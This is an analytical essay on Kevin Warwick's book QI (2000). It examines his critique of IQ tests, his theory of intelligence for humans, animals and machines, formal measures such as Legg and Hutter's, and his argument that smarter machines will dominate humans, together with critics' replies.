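# Kevin Warwick's QI: The Quest for Intelligence (2000): its arguments and reception

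## What is QI, and what does it say is wrong with IQ tests?

*QI: The Quest for Intelligence* is a popular science book by Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who was then professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) at the University of Reading. Piatkus published it in hardback on 24 August 2000 and in paperback in 2001. One bookseller lists it with another subtitle, "Why We Need to Change the Way We Think About Intelligence". Warwick attacks IQ tests, proposes a many-dimensional account of intelligence to replace them, and warns that machines will overtake people.

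Warwick came to the subject from engineering, with no training in psychology. Sian Griffiths, reviewing the book in *Slaves of the machines* (Times Higher Education, 2000), writes that he left school at 16 for British Telecom, studied for his A levels in his spare time and took a degree in electrical engineering as a mature student. He had been a professor at Reading since 1988, according to his magazine article *Cyborg 1.0* (2000). His earlier book *March of the Machines* (1997) argued that robots would become more intelligent than humans.

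In passages that a reader has copied from the first three pages of *QI*, Warwick (2000) argues that intelligence is the only sensible explanation for humans' dominance of the earth. One would therefore expect humans to know what intelligence is, yet he complains that "no universal definition has ever been decided upon". Warwick thinks this is dangerous as well as embarrassing, since people who cannot agree on what intelligence is will struggle to stop robots from having more of it. IQ tests matter here because they are the nearest thing to an agreed measure of intelligence, and his complaint would be much weaker if they measured it well.

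### What an IQ score is

An IQ, or intelligence quotient, is a person's score on a standardised test, scaled so that the average is 100 at every age. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is usually 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Gottfredson, an American professor of education and prominent defender of testing, writes in the short guide *Intelligence* (2011) that two strangers typically differ by 17 points and two full siblings by 12. The score shows where a person ranks among others of the same age. It has no natural unit, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70.

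The psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first such test after the French education ministry asked him in 1904 for a practical way to find children who would fail at school without extra help. It consisted of 30 short tasks, such as naming an everyday object or picking out the heavier of two items. Warwick retells this history in a later textbook, *Artificial intelligence the basics* (2012), and stresses that Binet never meant the test to show a child's general intelligence and worried that people would use it that way.

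### The case against the tests

In Griffiths's summary, Warwick treats IQ tests in *QI* as little more than "culturally conditioned quizzes". He remarks in the book that people have long taken a knowledge of the arts, classical music and literature as a sign of intelligence. His 2012 textbook gives a fuller version of the argument, though the wording may differ from that of *QI*. There he asks why knowing about classical music should count for more than knowing about football. He answers that pupils who do well in the approved subjects become the next generation of teachers and reward the same subjects.

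He also prints two questions from tests that he gave to students. One asks for the odd one out among five scrambled names, of which four belong to authors of fiction and the fifth is Einstein. Nobody can solve it without having heard of Defoe and Hardy. (As printed, one of the names unscrambles to "Austin", so a solver who knows how Jane Austen spelt hers is at a slight disadvantage.)

The example is fair, but it is an easy one to attack. Gottfredson points out that professionally administered tests must meet strict criteria, including a lack of cultural bias, and that the best are one-to-one oral tests that require little or no reading. Psychologists also separate the cultural part of test scores from the rest. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) describes the current standard model, in which "comprehension knowledge" covers what a culture values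 and teaches, while "fluid reasoning" covers new problems that learned habits cannot solve. Warwick's objection applies much more to tests of comprehension knowledge than to tests of fluid reasoning.

Warwick could answer that cultures teach people to be at ease with abstract puzzles, and some evidence supports him. Gottfredson reports that IQ scores in developed countries rose by about 3 points a decade over the past century. Genes don't change fast enough to explain that rise. The political scientist James Flynn, who documented it most thoroughly, attributed it partly to people learning to look at life through "scientific spectacles".

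Warwick's second objection is that IQ tests reduce intelligence to a single number. Griffiths quotes him as wanting intelligence to be considered "as a complex multi-dimensional facility". In the textbook, Warwick compares intelligence with sporting ability. Some people sprint well and others lift heavy weights, but nobody tries to sum up a person's body in a "physical quotient", and he argues that we shouldn't do it for the mind either.

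Whether one number makes sense is an empirical question, however attractive the comparison. It depends on whether people who do well at one task tend to do well at the others, and on mental tests they do. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a century ago that a person's score on a verbal test helps to predict their score in mathematics, even though the questions look different. He attributed the pattern to a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. His opponent Louis Thurstone argued for seven separate "primary abilities" but eventually conceded that *g* ran through all of them, while Spearman came to accept that there were subsidiary abilities too. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed the accumulated studies and arrived at a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, eight broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow ones below those. Breit and colleagues use a model descended from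 his.

So the psychologists whom Warwick attacks also think that intelligence has many dimensions. They add that these dimensions are correlated, and Warwick needs an answer to that. But the correlations describe how people differ from one another. They provide no scale for comparing a person with a spider or a computer, which is the comparison that most interests Warwick.

In the textbook, he also questions the evidence that IQ tests measure intelligence, which he says is just that people who do well in them also do well in school exams. The psychologist Ken Richardson makes a related criticism of the Victorian pioneer Francis Galton in *Understanding Intelligence*. He argues that if a tester picks the questions whose results agree with what he already believes about who is clever, the test cannot be more accurate than the belief. This doesn't seem to follow, since the makers of the first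 thermometers also had little to go on beyond what felt hot and cold, yet they ended up with instruments that correct our sense of touch. But people had good reason to trust thermometers over touch because the instruments fitted into a well-tested theory of heat, whereas even Gottfredson concedes that *g* is hard to pin down and that researchers must understand it from its effects.

The last charge concerns how governments used the scores. According to the publisher's synopsis, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, the book describes how the United States used low IQ scores as a basis for "voluntary" sterilisation and for turning away refugees from Nazism. In the textbook, Warwick dates the sterilisations in Virginia up to 1972. The historian David Brydan says in Unseen Histories' *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan* that many early intelligence scientists supported eugenics,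 the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, and that some of the programmes they had in mind involved mass sterilisation.

This history doesn't show that the tests were inaccurate. A sterilisation board could have used a perfectly accurate test in the same way, and it would have been just as wrong. The history is relevant to accuracy only where the cultural objection also applies. A refugee who takes a test full of another country's common knowledge will score badly whatever his ability, and an official may then mistake the score for a measure of his intelligence.

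### Chat shows, coffee and chocolate

Griffiths describes a chapter of *QI*, "How to improve your IQ test results", in which Warwick reports an experiment on students at the University of Reading. Those who watched *Richard and Judy*, a teatime television chat show, did better than those who read or who struggled with the *Times* crossword.

The best-known figures come from press reports of Warwick's April 2004 talk to a conference of personnel managers, and they may not match the chapter exactly. Akbar (2004), in *TV 'better for brain power than a book'*, reported that 200 students took part. Scores rose by an average of 5 points after the chat show and 3 after a cup of coffee, but fell after half an hour with a book. An episode of *Friends* raised women's scores and lowered men's, while a documentary about robots raised men's scores and had little effect on women's. Personnel Today's *Coffee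 is top tipple for improving performance* (2004) reported that Warwick also said alcohol helps, while orange juice and last-minute revision hinder. His textbook gives the same gains for the chat show and coffee, and losses of 6 points for reading, 4 for playing with a construction toy and 3 for chocolate.

These numbers are hard to interpret because none of the accounts gives the size of the groups, the spread of the scores or the way Warwick assigned students to activities. The accounts also describe different designs. In Akbar's report, the students did an activity and then took a test. In the textbook, they took a test, spent half an hour on an activity with a set food or drink, and then took a second test.

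A rough calculation shows why the group sizes matter. The reports mention at least eight activities, so suppose, purely for illustration, that each group had 20 students and that scores had the usual standard deviation of 15. The standard error of the difference between two group averages, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces, is then

15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 4.7 points.

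The chat show's 5-point advantage is about one standard error and could easily be luck. Splitting each group into ten men and ten women raises the standard error to 6.7 points, which makes the findings about *Friends* and the robots even weaker.

The before-and-after design would help Warwick's case, since each student serves as his or her own comparison. If first and second scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls to about 3 points, but five points is still less than two standard errors. The 11-point gap between the chat show and reading is the gap between the best and worst reported results, and even among eight groups with no real differences, the best and worst would be about 6 points apart on average. The effect may be real, but the experiment would need to be repeated before anyone used it to advise students.

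The second design has another problem, which is that people do better on a test the second time they take it. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people in three rounds and found a gain of about 10 IQ points each time. Averages from earlier studies are lower. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a 2025 review, puts them at 0.37 to 0.42 of a standard deviation (roughly 6 IQ points) when the test is identical and 0.22 to 0.23 (roughly 3 points) when people take an alternate form. Gains are larger when the interval is short, and Warwick's was only half an hour. If his figures are raw changes, a student might have gained about as much from doing nothing between the tests as the 5 points gained after *Richard and Judy*. The losses would then be puzzling, unless the second test was harder or he measured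 each group against the average of all the groups. A control group that did nothing between the tests would have settled the matter, but no account mentions one.

Warwick did include a comparison group in a similar 2001 study of breakfast. Fifty children aged eight to eleven ate a set breakfast every day for a month, in five groups of ten: bacon sandwiches, egg on toast, cornflakes, toast with orange juice, or whatever they normally had. They took reasoning tests at the start, halfway through and at the end. The toast and orange juice group improved most, followed by bacon, cereal and eggs, and Warwick credited the protein in foods like bacon and the vitamins in fruit juice. *Captain Cyborg becomes nutritionist and mind-reader in one day*, an article in The Register, a technology news site that often mocked Warwick, called the experiment "so poor as to be worse than worthless". The article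 gives few reasons for its scorn, but there are clear grounds for doubting the results. With ten children in a group, and the same assumptions as before, chance alone would typically put two groups 6.7 points apart. Orange juice, which was part of the children's most successful breakfast, was also one of the drinks that lowered the students' scores.

Even if the swings are real, they would not show that television makes anyone cleverer, and Warwick does not say they do. In the textbook he complains that the media took it that way, and concludes only that it may be best to relax before an exam. The swings would hardly show that IQ tests are unsound, either. Gottfredson notes that people who are tired, hungry or distracted perform below their best, and that caffeine makes them more alert for a while without making them more intelligent. Similarly, most people are slightly taller in the morning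 than at night, but a tape measure is still a sound way to measure height. The important question is whether people keep roughly the same order when they are retested, and they do. Breit and colleagues pooled 205 studies with 87,408 participants and found that, for people tested at 20 and again five years later, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.76, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position.

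Small swings do matter to someone close to a cut-off. If a school or a state acts on a fixed score, 5 points either way can decide a case, and the outcome should not depend on a cup of coffee. Breit and colleagues take a test-retest correlation of 0.8 as the minimum for decisions about individuals. In children, they expect scores to reach it only after the age of seven and only over short intervals, but Binet's test was for children from the age of three.

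### Genes and upbringing

Reports of *QI* seem to conflict on how much of intelligence is inherited. Griffiths says Warwick favours genes over upbringing by 60:40, rather than the more controversial 80:20. But a reader quotes a passage from page 58 in which Warwick calls it "just plain silly" to apply percentages to intelligence at all, and likens it to asking how much of an athlete's performance comes from the body and how much from training. The textbook contains both attitudes within a few pages. He compares intelligence to a cake, whose quality depends on the ingredients and the baking together, and then reports that most research papers put the inherited share at 60 to 80 per cent.

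He may well have held both views in 2000 without contradiction, because the percentages answer a different question from the one he calls silly. Gottfredson defines heritability as the share of the *variation* in a particular population that goes with variation in its genes. It doesn't measure how much of one person's intelligence came from the genes, and Warwick's athlete is a good answer to that question. There is also no single ratio. Gottfredson's figure is 80 per cent for adults in the West but under 30 per cent for children too young for school, so 60:40 and 80:20 could both be right for people of different ages.

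## How does the book define intelligence for animals and machines as well as people?

Because Warwick objects to IQ, he needs a measure that works for a spider or a computer as well as for a student. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, the book offers an "entirely new theory" that unites human, animal and artificial intelligence. Griffiths outlines the theory in her review, and the passages a reader copied from *QI* apply it to robots. The fuller argument comes from Warwick's later textbook, whose examples may differ from those in *QI*, though one reader found the animal and insect chapters of *QI* full of interesting cases.

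### Many abilities, many judges

Warwick's theory starts from his objection to the single IQ score, which is that intelligence consists of many abilities. He also calls intelligence subjective, meaning that the people judging it decide which abilities count. A literature teacher and a football coach may judge the same boy's intelligence differently, and on this view neither is necessarily wrong. In the textbook he says that intelligence also depends on who or what they are judging, so anyone assessing a being should consider its body, mental make-up, social needs and environment. He mainly objects to judging animals and machines by how well they do what humans do well.

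Griffiths reports in Times Higher Education that Warwick turned this into a "hypersphere" test, which individuals can tailor to their own specifications. A hypersphere is the equivalent of a sphere in more than three dimensions, with every point at the same distance from the centre. Griffiths gives no formula, but the natural reading is that each ability has its own direction, and a being's skill is a distance from the centre along it. A perfect sphere would be an odd way to represent anyone, since it extends equally far in every direction and Warwick's point is that abilities are uneven. Perhaps the sphere represents all the abilities a being could have, and each creature fills an uneven part of it.

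Warwick's passages on robots show why he distrusted the human standard. On page 178 of *QI*, he writes that robots could sense ultraviolet, infrared, radar and ultrasonics as well as having vision and touch, so the world appears very different to robots with different sensors. Humans all have roughly the same senses, and if one person manages a feat then others probably can too, but machines vary so much that one machine's failure doesn't show that every machine would fail. He adds on page 181 that humans could not understand what robots were communicating to each other about surroundings that humans cannot sense. On page 184 he says that expecting machines to communicate in a human language is as biased as expecting humans to respond efficiently to "parallel infrared". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made that expectation look more reasonable, but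 his point still holds for machines that weren't built to talk.

### Bees, tea and aliens

In his later textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Warwick describes animals whose skills have little in common with ours. A bee that has found pollen dances at the hive entrance, and the length and angle of the dance show other bees how far to fly and in what direction relative to the sun. Water spiders build a diving bell out of silk, fill it with air and wait underwater for shrimps. An octopus that watches through a glass partition while another octopus chooses between coloured objects can then make the same choices. Green herons drop food into the water and catch the fish that come for it. People more easily recognise intelligence in chimpanzees, which plan hunting trips and blame others, and Warwick suspects that this is because chimpanzee abilities are close to our own.

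Warwick argues that it would be wrong to call a creature or a machine stupid because it cannot make a cup of tea, which is "a very human task" and a fair test only between humans. He says people seldom compare themselves with an animal or a machine at something it does well, because the result would be less flattering.

He also asks the reader to imagine an alien whose main sense is a kind of infrared. It might look at Earth and not recognize humans as intelligent. A telephone network passes the usual textbook tests for life, such as growth and movement, if the alien counts electrical pulses as well as chemistry. The alien might conclude that a networked intelligence ran the planet and that humans were its "small drone-like" servants. The example is good at making readers notice their own assumptions, but it is weak evidence that intelligence depends on the observer. People built the telephone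 network and can switch it off, so an alien who thought the network was in charge would be mistaken.

Research on octopuses better supports the advice about bodies and environments. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, reviews laboratory studies in which octopuses learned to navigate simple mazes and unscrew jars, but slowly and with mixed results. Yet some captive octopuses work out within minutes that they can put out bright aquarium lights by squirting water at them. Hoffmann suggests that the laboratory tasks may not motivate the animals. Most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, which can taste as well as touch. To find out whether the brain also controls the arms, scientists designed a test around this anatomy rather than a human's. They built a transparent maze in which an arm had to leave the water to reach the food, and so lost its chemical guidance. Most of the octopuses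 succeeded by using their eyes to direct the arm.

But Hoffmann also distinguishes intelligence from sensory ability, a distinction that is blurred in Warwick's robots. Hoffmann doesn't count an octopus's excellent eyes or a dog's remarkable sense of smell as intelligence. By the same reasoning, fitting a robot with radar doesn't make it more intelligent, any more than putting on night-vision goggles makes a soldier more intelligent. Extra senses give a being more information, which it may need more intelligence to use.

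### When the ranking depends on the judge

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of abilities. The numbers are made up for illustration and are not Warwick's. Suppose a human and a machine have these scores out of ten:

| | Arithmetic | Social language | Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Machine | 9 | 2 | 8 |

A judge who cares most about conversation gives the three abilities weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives

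human: (0.2 × 2) + (0.6 × 9) + (0.2 × 3) = 6.4

machine: (0.2 × 9) + (0.6 × 2) + (0.2 × 8) = 4.6

Another judge, who runs a weather station, chooses 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The human then gets 3.1 and the machine 7.9, which reverses the ranking although neither of them has changed.

Even when every ability gets equal weight, the way the list is drawn up affects the result, because splitting an ability into several gives it more weight in total. With the original three abilities weighted equally, the machine wins by 6.3 to 4.7. If social language is divided into conversation, tact and reading faces, each with the same scores as before, and all five abilities are weighted equally, the human wins by 6.4 to 4.6, the same result as with the judge who favoured conversation. Using the original list, a judge who agrees with Hoffmann about sensing and splits the remaining weight evenly between the other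 two abilities finds a tie at 5.5.

So does the theory measure anything? The separate scores can be objective, since anyone can count how many sums the machine gets right, and only the total depends on the judge. Some rankings don't depend on the judge either. If the machine's score for social language rose to 10, it would beat the human at everything and therefore under any weights, which is the kind of result that Warwick's forecast about machines would need. (A determined judge could still add tea-making to the list.)

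The scores need common units, but these are hard to find for beings as different as a bee and a person. Warwick rejects a simple count of brain cells and suggests that energy use might be a better starting point. He says the brain accounts for up to 22 per cent of the body's energy needs in humans, 9 per cent in chimpanzees and less in insects. But he also says a machine that doesn't move spends nearly all its energy on processing information, so a pocket calculator would score higher than any person by this measure.

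Fixing the list of criteria in advance is one way to restrain the judges. Robohub's *what is artificial intelligence or can machines think* presents a roboticist's scheme with four axes: morphological, swarm, individual and social intelligence. Robots generally have only two of these, while animals typically have three and sometimes all four. The roboticist says the comparison is very approximate, but it at least gives people who use it the same criteria.

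Warwick warns researchers to avoid "at all costs" choosing a measure to reach the conclusion they wanted. He says in the textbook that a professor in Germany in 1911 had to have a head at least 52 centimetres round. Bayerthal, a medical authority of the time, said there was no need to ask about the heads of women of genius because there were none. A test that each person can tailor makes it very easy to choose a measure in this way. Warwick could exclude head size because it is not an ability, but a man like Bayerthal could then put all the weight on whichever ability he thought men had more of.

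Warwick's claim that intelligence is whatever the judge values also conflicts with his advice about animals. If the claim were true, someone who called a bee stupid because it can't make tea would not be mistaken, yet Warwick clearly thinks that person is wrong. If Warwick is right, some standards are better than others, and intelligence isn't subjective. The animal examples support a more modest claim, that intelligence is relative to a body and a way of life. That doesn't make it a matter of opinion, just as whether a shoe fits depends on the foot and not on what anyone thinks.

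### What Gardner had already said

The theory was less new than the synopsis suggests. The psychologist Howard Gardner had argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several separate intelligences. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) lists them as linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial and bodily-kinaesthetic, and two for understanding oneself and other people. Gardner defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products that are "valued within one or more cultural settings" (quoted in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, 2007). Gardner had therefore already said that intelligence is multi-dimensional and that other people's values help decide what counts as intelligence.

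Gardner identified his intelligences from the structure of the human brain, so his list applies to people, and a judge cannot add to it. Warwick extends the idea to spiders and computers and lets each judge choose which abilities count. Extending it was worthwhile, although Warwick later told Bright, in *Cyborgs and I*, that Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, had described machines as intelligent in a different way from humans. He admitted that "I'm not looking at it in any new way". The freedom he gives to judges is probably the most original part of the theory, but it is also the weakest.

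### Bacteria and chess programs

In the textbook, Warwick does offer a standard that doesn't depend on who is judging. He defines intelligence as the range of "information-processing processes that collectively enable a being to autonomously pursue its survival". He seems to have held a similar view soon after *QI*, since Legg and Hutter's collection quotes him from an October 2003 newspaper article as calling intelligence "the mental ability to sustain successful life". In 1992, the psychologist Anne Anastasi had similarly described intelligence as the combination of abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture.

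Legg and Hutter point out that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Warwick can avoid that conclusion because he defines intelligence by the information processing that a being does in order to survive, and a bacterium does very little, however well it survives. He would still have to grant it some intelligence, but that would be consistent with his telling Bright that a sea slug has intelligence even if its decisions are "fairly trivial".

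Chess programs are a bigger problem for Warwick's definition. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did nothing to keep itself in existence. By that definition it had no intelligence, and nor does a program that diagnoses diseases better than a doctor. Yet Warwick tells Bright that "machines are intelligent now". Even if useful machines survive because people look after them, they are not pursuing their survival autonomously. The definition also fits human beings badly. Proving a theorem seldom helps anyone to stay alive, and a prisoner may use great intelligence to plan a hunger strike.

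### A formula in place of the judge

Most of these difficulties disappear if survival becomes one goal among many, and this is how Legg and Hutter proceed. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a maze or a game. Because nobody can explain a goal in words to every possible agent, the environment supplies a numerical reward, much as a trainer rewards a dog with a biscuit. The score of an agent π is

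Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts eight times as much as one that takes 13.

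This is a weighted sum, like the totals for the human and the machine above, but complexity now sets the weights. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They say IQ tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

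The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score, but for a different reason from Warwick's. Deep Blue is superb at chess but useless at everything else, so a crude program that records which actions brought rewards would outscore it. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether humans would score very well, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

Their measure depends partly on the choice of computer, although they say it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". The length of the shortest program varies with the computer that runs it, and they concede that switching to another one can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference computers. Nobody can calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to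 build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shares their interest in performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The measure still requires somebody to make choices, but far fewer than Warwick's test does, and everyone can see what they are.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept almost the same definition but think that no formula can produce a single fair ranking. There are too many possible goals and environments, and any way of listing and weighting them is arbitrary. They say one model might give a system a score of 3.56 and an equally plausible model a very different one. Calling a language model unintelligent because its server does nothing in a desert without a power source might be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our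 poor skills in the sea. Their argument is close to Warwick's, but he lets each judge produce a ranking, while they advise people to resist asking which kind of being is smarter overall.

### Giving a human test to a machine

In her review, Griffiths asks what people should conclude if a computer gets a higher IQ score than a member of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already score above the human average. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that such a score is not strong evidence of human-like intelligence until someone shows that the test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. They compare it to the reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number, though nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot had died.

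The property they ask for is measurement invariance. If two test-takers have the same amount of a trait, they should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model, the score on question *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question responds to it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. If λᵢ differs between people and language models, the same score may not indicate the same amount of the trait.

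Comparing people and programs on personality tests can mislead. Human averages on a five-point scale are often near the middle. Because some questions are worded in the opposite direction from others, a program that gives the same answer to every question can also average near the middle, which makes its "personality" look human. Sühr and colleagues also cite experiments by Jung and colleagues (2026), who compared models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour on related tasks and concluded that the tests do not transfer to models.

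The argument from measurement invariance is a better objection to the human standard than Warwick's, because it concerns what a score means and so applies whether a machine's score is too low or too high. Warwick complains mainly that the standard is unfair to machines, but it can also make them look more capable than they are. Legg and Hutter warned that a machine consisting only of routines for answering IQ questions might score respectably and be next to useless outside the test.

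Sühr and colleagues also face the difficulty Warwick raised on page 178 about generalising from one machine to another. Test designers must calibrate a test on a representative sample, but nobody has settled what that would be for language models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 of them, many derived from a few originals. But Sühr and colleagues want new tests for machines, based on explicit theories that experiments could prove wrong, rather than tests that each person tailors to their own preferences.

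Human tasks will still be the right test for some purposes. A hospital that wants a robot to make tea should test whether it can, because a robot that can't is unsuitable even if it sees well in infrared.

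## Why did Warwick expect machines to surpass people, and does the argument hold?

Warwick's warning about machines rests on an argument he had already made in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an essay for Times Higher Education. Many animals are stronger or faster than humans, so he concludes that our intelligence must be what puts us in charge of the earth. He says that machines are becoming more intelligent all the time, and that once they match us, we must be ready for "a life of slavery", perhaps with human farms and human pets.

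Warwick repeats the argument in *QI*. According to passages a reader copied out, he writes on the opening pages that if people allow robots to become more intelligent than humans, the robots will dominate the earth. On page 213 he writes, "The sword of life is intelligence," and adds that humans have lived by that sword with other creatures and will die by it in the hands of robots.

The dominance argument can be set out like this:

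1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Anything more intelligent than humans will dominate humans for the same reason.
3. Machines will become more intelligent than humans.
4. So machines will dominate humans.

Warwick's conclusion follows from his premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. He thought the only real question was whether machines could become more intelligent than people, but the claim that greater intelligence leads to dominance is at least as doubtful.

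### More cells, more senses and a network

On page 209 of *QI*, Warwick predicts that in twenty to thirty years, between 2020 and 2030, human intelligence will be much as it is now, while computers "will almost certainly have outstripped us". He had been gloomier in November 1996, when he told reporters that people were all right for ten years but that there could be apocalyptic consequences after 15 to 20, according to a Reuters story that Blanco-Losada reposted in an online message, *Re* (1996). In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he gave computers 20 to 30 years to match the power of human brains.

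One reason Warwick gives on page 209 is size. The human brain has 100 billion highly connected cells, and he expects machines to have more cells with denser connections. But a large network is useless until something sets its connections well, and we can't work out from the number of cells how that will happen. In a later textbook, Warwick rejects a simple count of brain cells as a measure of intelligence.

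Warwick also expects machines to sense the world in more ways than people can. This is a weaker reason, because having more senses is not the same as being more intelligent. Bats, for example, can navigate by ultrasound, but this has given them no power over people.

Warwick's best reason for expecting machines to surpass people is that machines can be networked. On page 198 he writes that the intelligence of the future is "certainly the intelligence of networks", and hopes that the machines running the network will think human intelligence worth including. People pass on what they know slowly, by talking and teaching, and much of it gets lost. If one machine could send another what it had learned, a whole population of machines could improve together.

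### Happy and Bashful

Warwick thought that his own robots had already begun to do this. On 15 November 1996, a robot at Reading learned to move around without hitting things and passed the behaviour over the internet to a robot in Buffalo, New York. Goldbaum's *Robot Teachers* describes the experiment from the American end. The Buffalo robot was called Happy and the Reading robot Bashful. Both were three-wheeled vehicles about six inches across, with four ultrasonic sensors that measured the distance to nearby objects. Their makers had given them the rules that it is good to go forward and good to move away from objects.

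Happy stood still while it received the information from Bashful. It then moved erratically, but was soon moving smoothly around its cardboard enclosure without touching the sides. When a slippery floor or dusty wheels made it bump into the wall, it slowed down. The robots also swapped roles, so that each passed what it had learned to the other.

The method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a reward. Kelly, Keating and Warwick (1997) report in *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots* that a robot given another robot's experiences learned faster and more reliably than one without them.

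In *QI*, Warwick writes that the first robot programmed the second "without human intervention". A reader who quotes the passage on Goodreads found this baffling. The reader assumed that people had programmed the first robot to program the second, and so couldn't see why the experiment mattered.

The reader is right about the transfer. Warwick's group had built the robots, written their programs and decided what they should try to achieve. The group had also fixed the set of "fuzzy automata", the units in which the robots stored their responses, and Ashdown and Mitchell (2005), in *Dynamic automata for mobile robot learning*, acknowledge criticism that the choice was arbitrary. But the robots learned the details of their behaviour themselves. Nobody had specified exactly when Happy should turn left, for example. Warwick told Salon that the experiment showed that robots "aren't just programmed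 to do what you want them to do", and that is true of those details.

The experiment therefore supports Warwick's point about networks. It gives much less support to his fear of a takeover, since both robots kept their original aim of moving forward and avoiding objects. Each robot also lost anything it had learned from the other when it was switched off.

### More intelligent according to whom?

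The forecast also conflicts with the rest of the book. Warwick holds that intelligence is subjective, so the judge decides which abilities count. On that view, the claim that "machines will be more intelligent than humans" is incomplete unless he says who is judging. A judge who cares about arithmetic could have called machines more intelligent in 1950, but it might be a long time before they satisfy a judge who cares about comforting a frightened child.

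Anyone would agree that machines had surpassed people if the machines were better at everything. Warwick seems to have had this standard in mind when he asked Salon in what ways the human brain would remain ahead. But it is a very demanding standard, because machines fail it as long as people are better at one thing.

Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the revised edition of Warwick's earlier book, suggests one thing that people might always keep. If humans judge music by their own response to it, humans will have an advantage in composing it. (Machines could of course make music for one another.)

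A better way to repair the argument is to drop the claim about intelligence in general. Warwick only needs machines to be better than people at whatever gives one group power over another, such as planning, persuading people, designing weapons or making money. These abilities give power whether or not people consider them the highest form of intelligence.

This repair risks making the argument circular. Andrew complains that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which gives the argument "a flavour of tautology". If intelligence just means whatever brings dominance, the more intelligent side will dominate by definition, and we learn nothing about machines. Warwick would have to name the abilities first, then show that they bring power and that machines will have more of them.

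### Could machines get that far?

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, thought Warwick had badly underestimated the problem. Humphrys (1997), in *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, says there was no obvious way to get from "rather useless robots and brittle software programs" to human-level intelligence, and that the field might need another one or two hundred years. He advises anyone who fears a robot takeover to watch the robots fall over at a robotics conference. He had also heard that in that summer's robot football competition the losing player scored all five goals, three of them own goals.

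Humphrys's more interesting objection is that people did not become intelligent alone. They grew up among parents and other children, in societies that had developed their languages over a very long time. A robot alone in a laboratory has none of this, and we couldn't give millions of robots the room to develop societies of their own because "the planet is already full". He therefore expected AI to stall at about the level of *Homo erectus*, an early human ancestor. Humphrys (2000) adds in *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* that most of our intelligence may be in our culture, including our books and machines, and wonders whether we'll have a robotic chimpanzee by 2100.

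Warwick had no good answer to this in 2000, as far as the surviving passages show, but there is one now. Humphrys was right that machines needed culture, but wrong that it had to be their own. Language models acquire most of their knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing.

Mark Bishop, a former colleague of Warwick's at Reading, argues that no amount of progress will let computation reproduce the whole of the human mind. He gives three reasons in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*.

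The first concerns consciousness. A program that runs for a limited time on a fixed input just passes through a list of states. A rock passes through a series of physical states too, and we could pair each one with a state on the program's list. If going through the list were enough to produce consciousness, the rock would also be conscious. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that running a program can't make a machine conscious.

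He then turns to understanding and uses the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines following a program's instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. He could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding them, and a computer following the same instructions would not understand them either.

Even if both arguments are right, they barely weaken Warwick's. In his 1997 essay, he had already accepted that machines might never be conscious in the way humans are, but denied that this would stop them from being more intelligent. Searle's argument doesn't limit what a machine can do either, because the room in his thought experiment gives perfect answers. A country's defeat by a machine would be serious even if the machine didn't understand its own strategy.

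Unlike his other reasons, Bishop's last one concerns ability. He draws on the physicist Roger Penrose, who relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules that can express basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so must be doing something that no machine bound by such rules can do.

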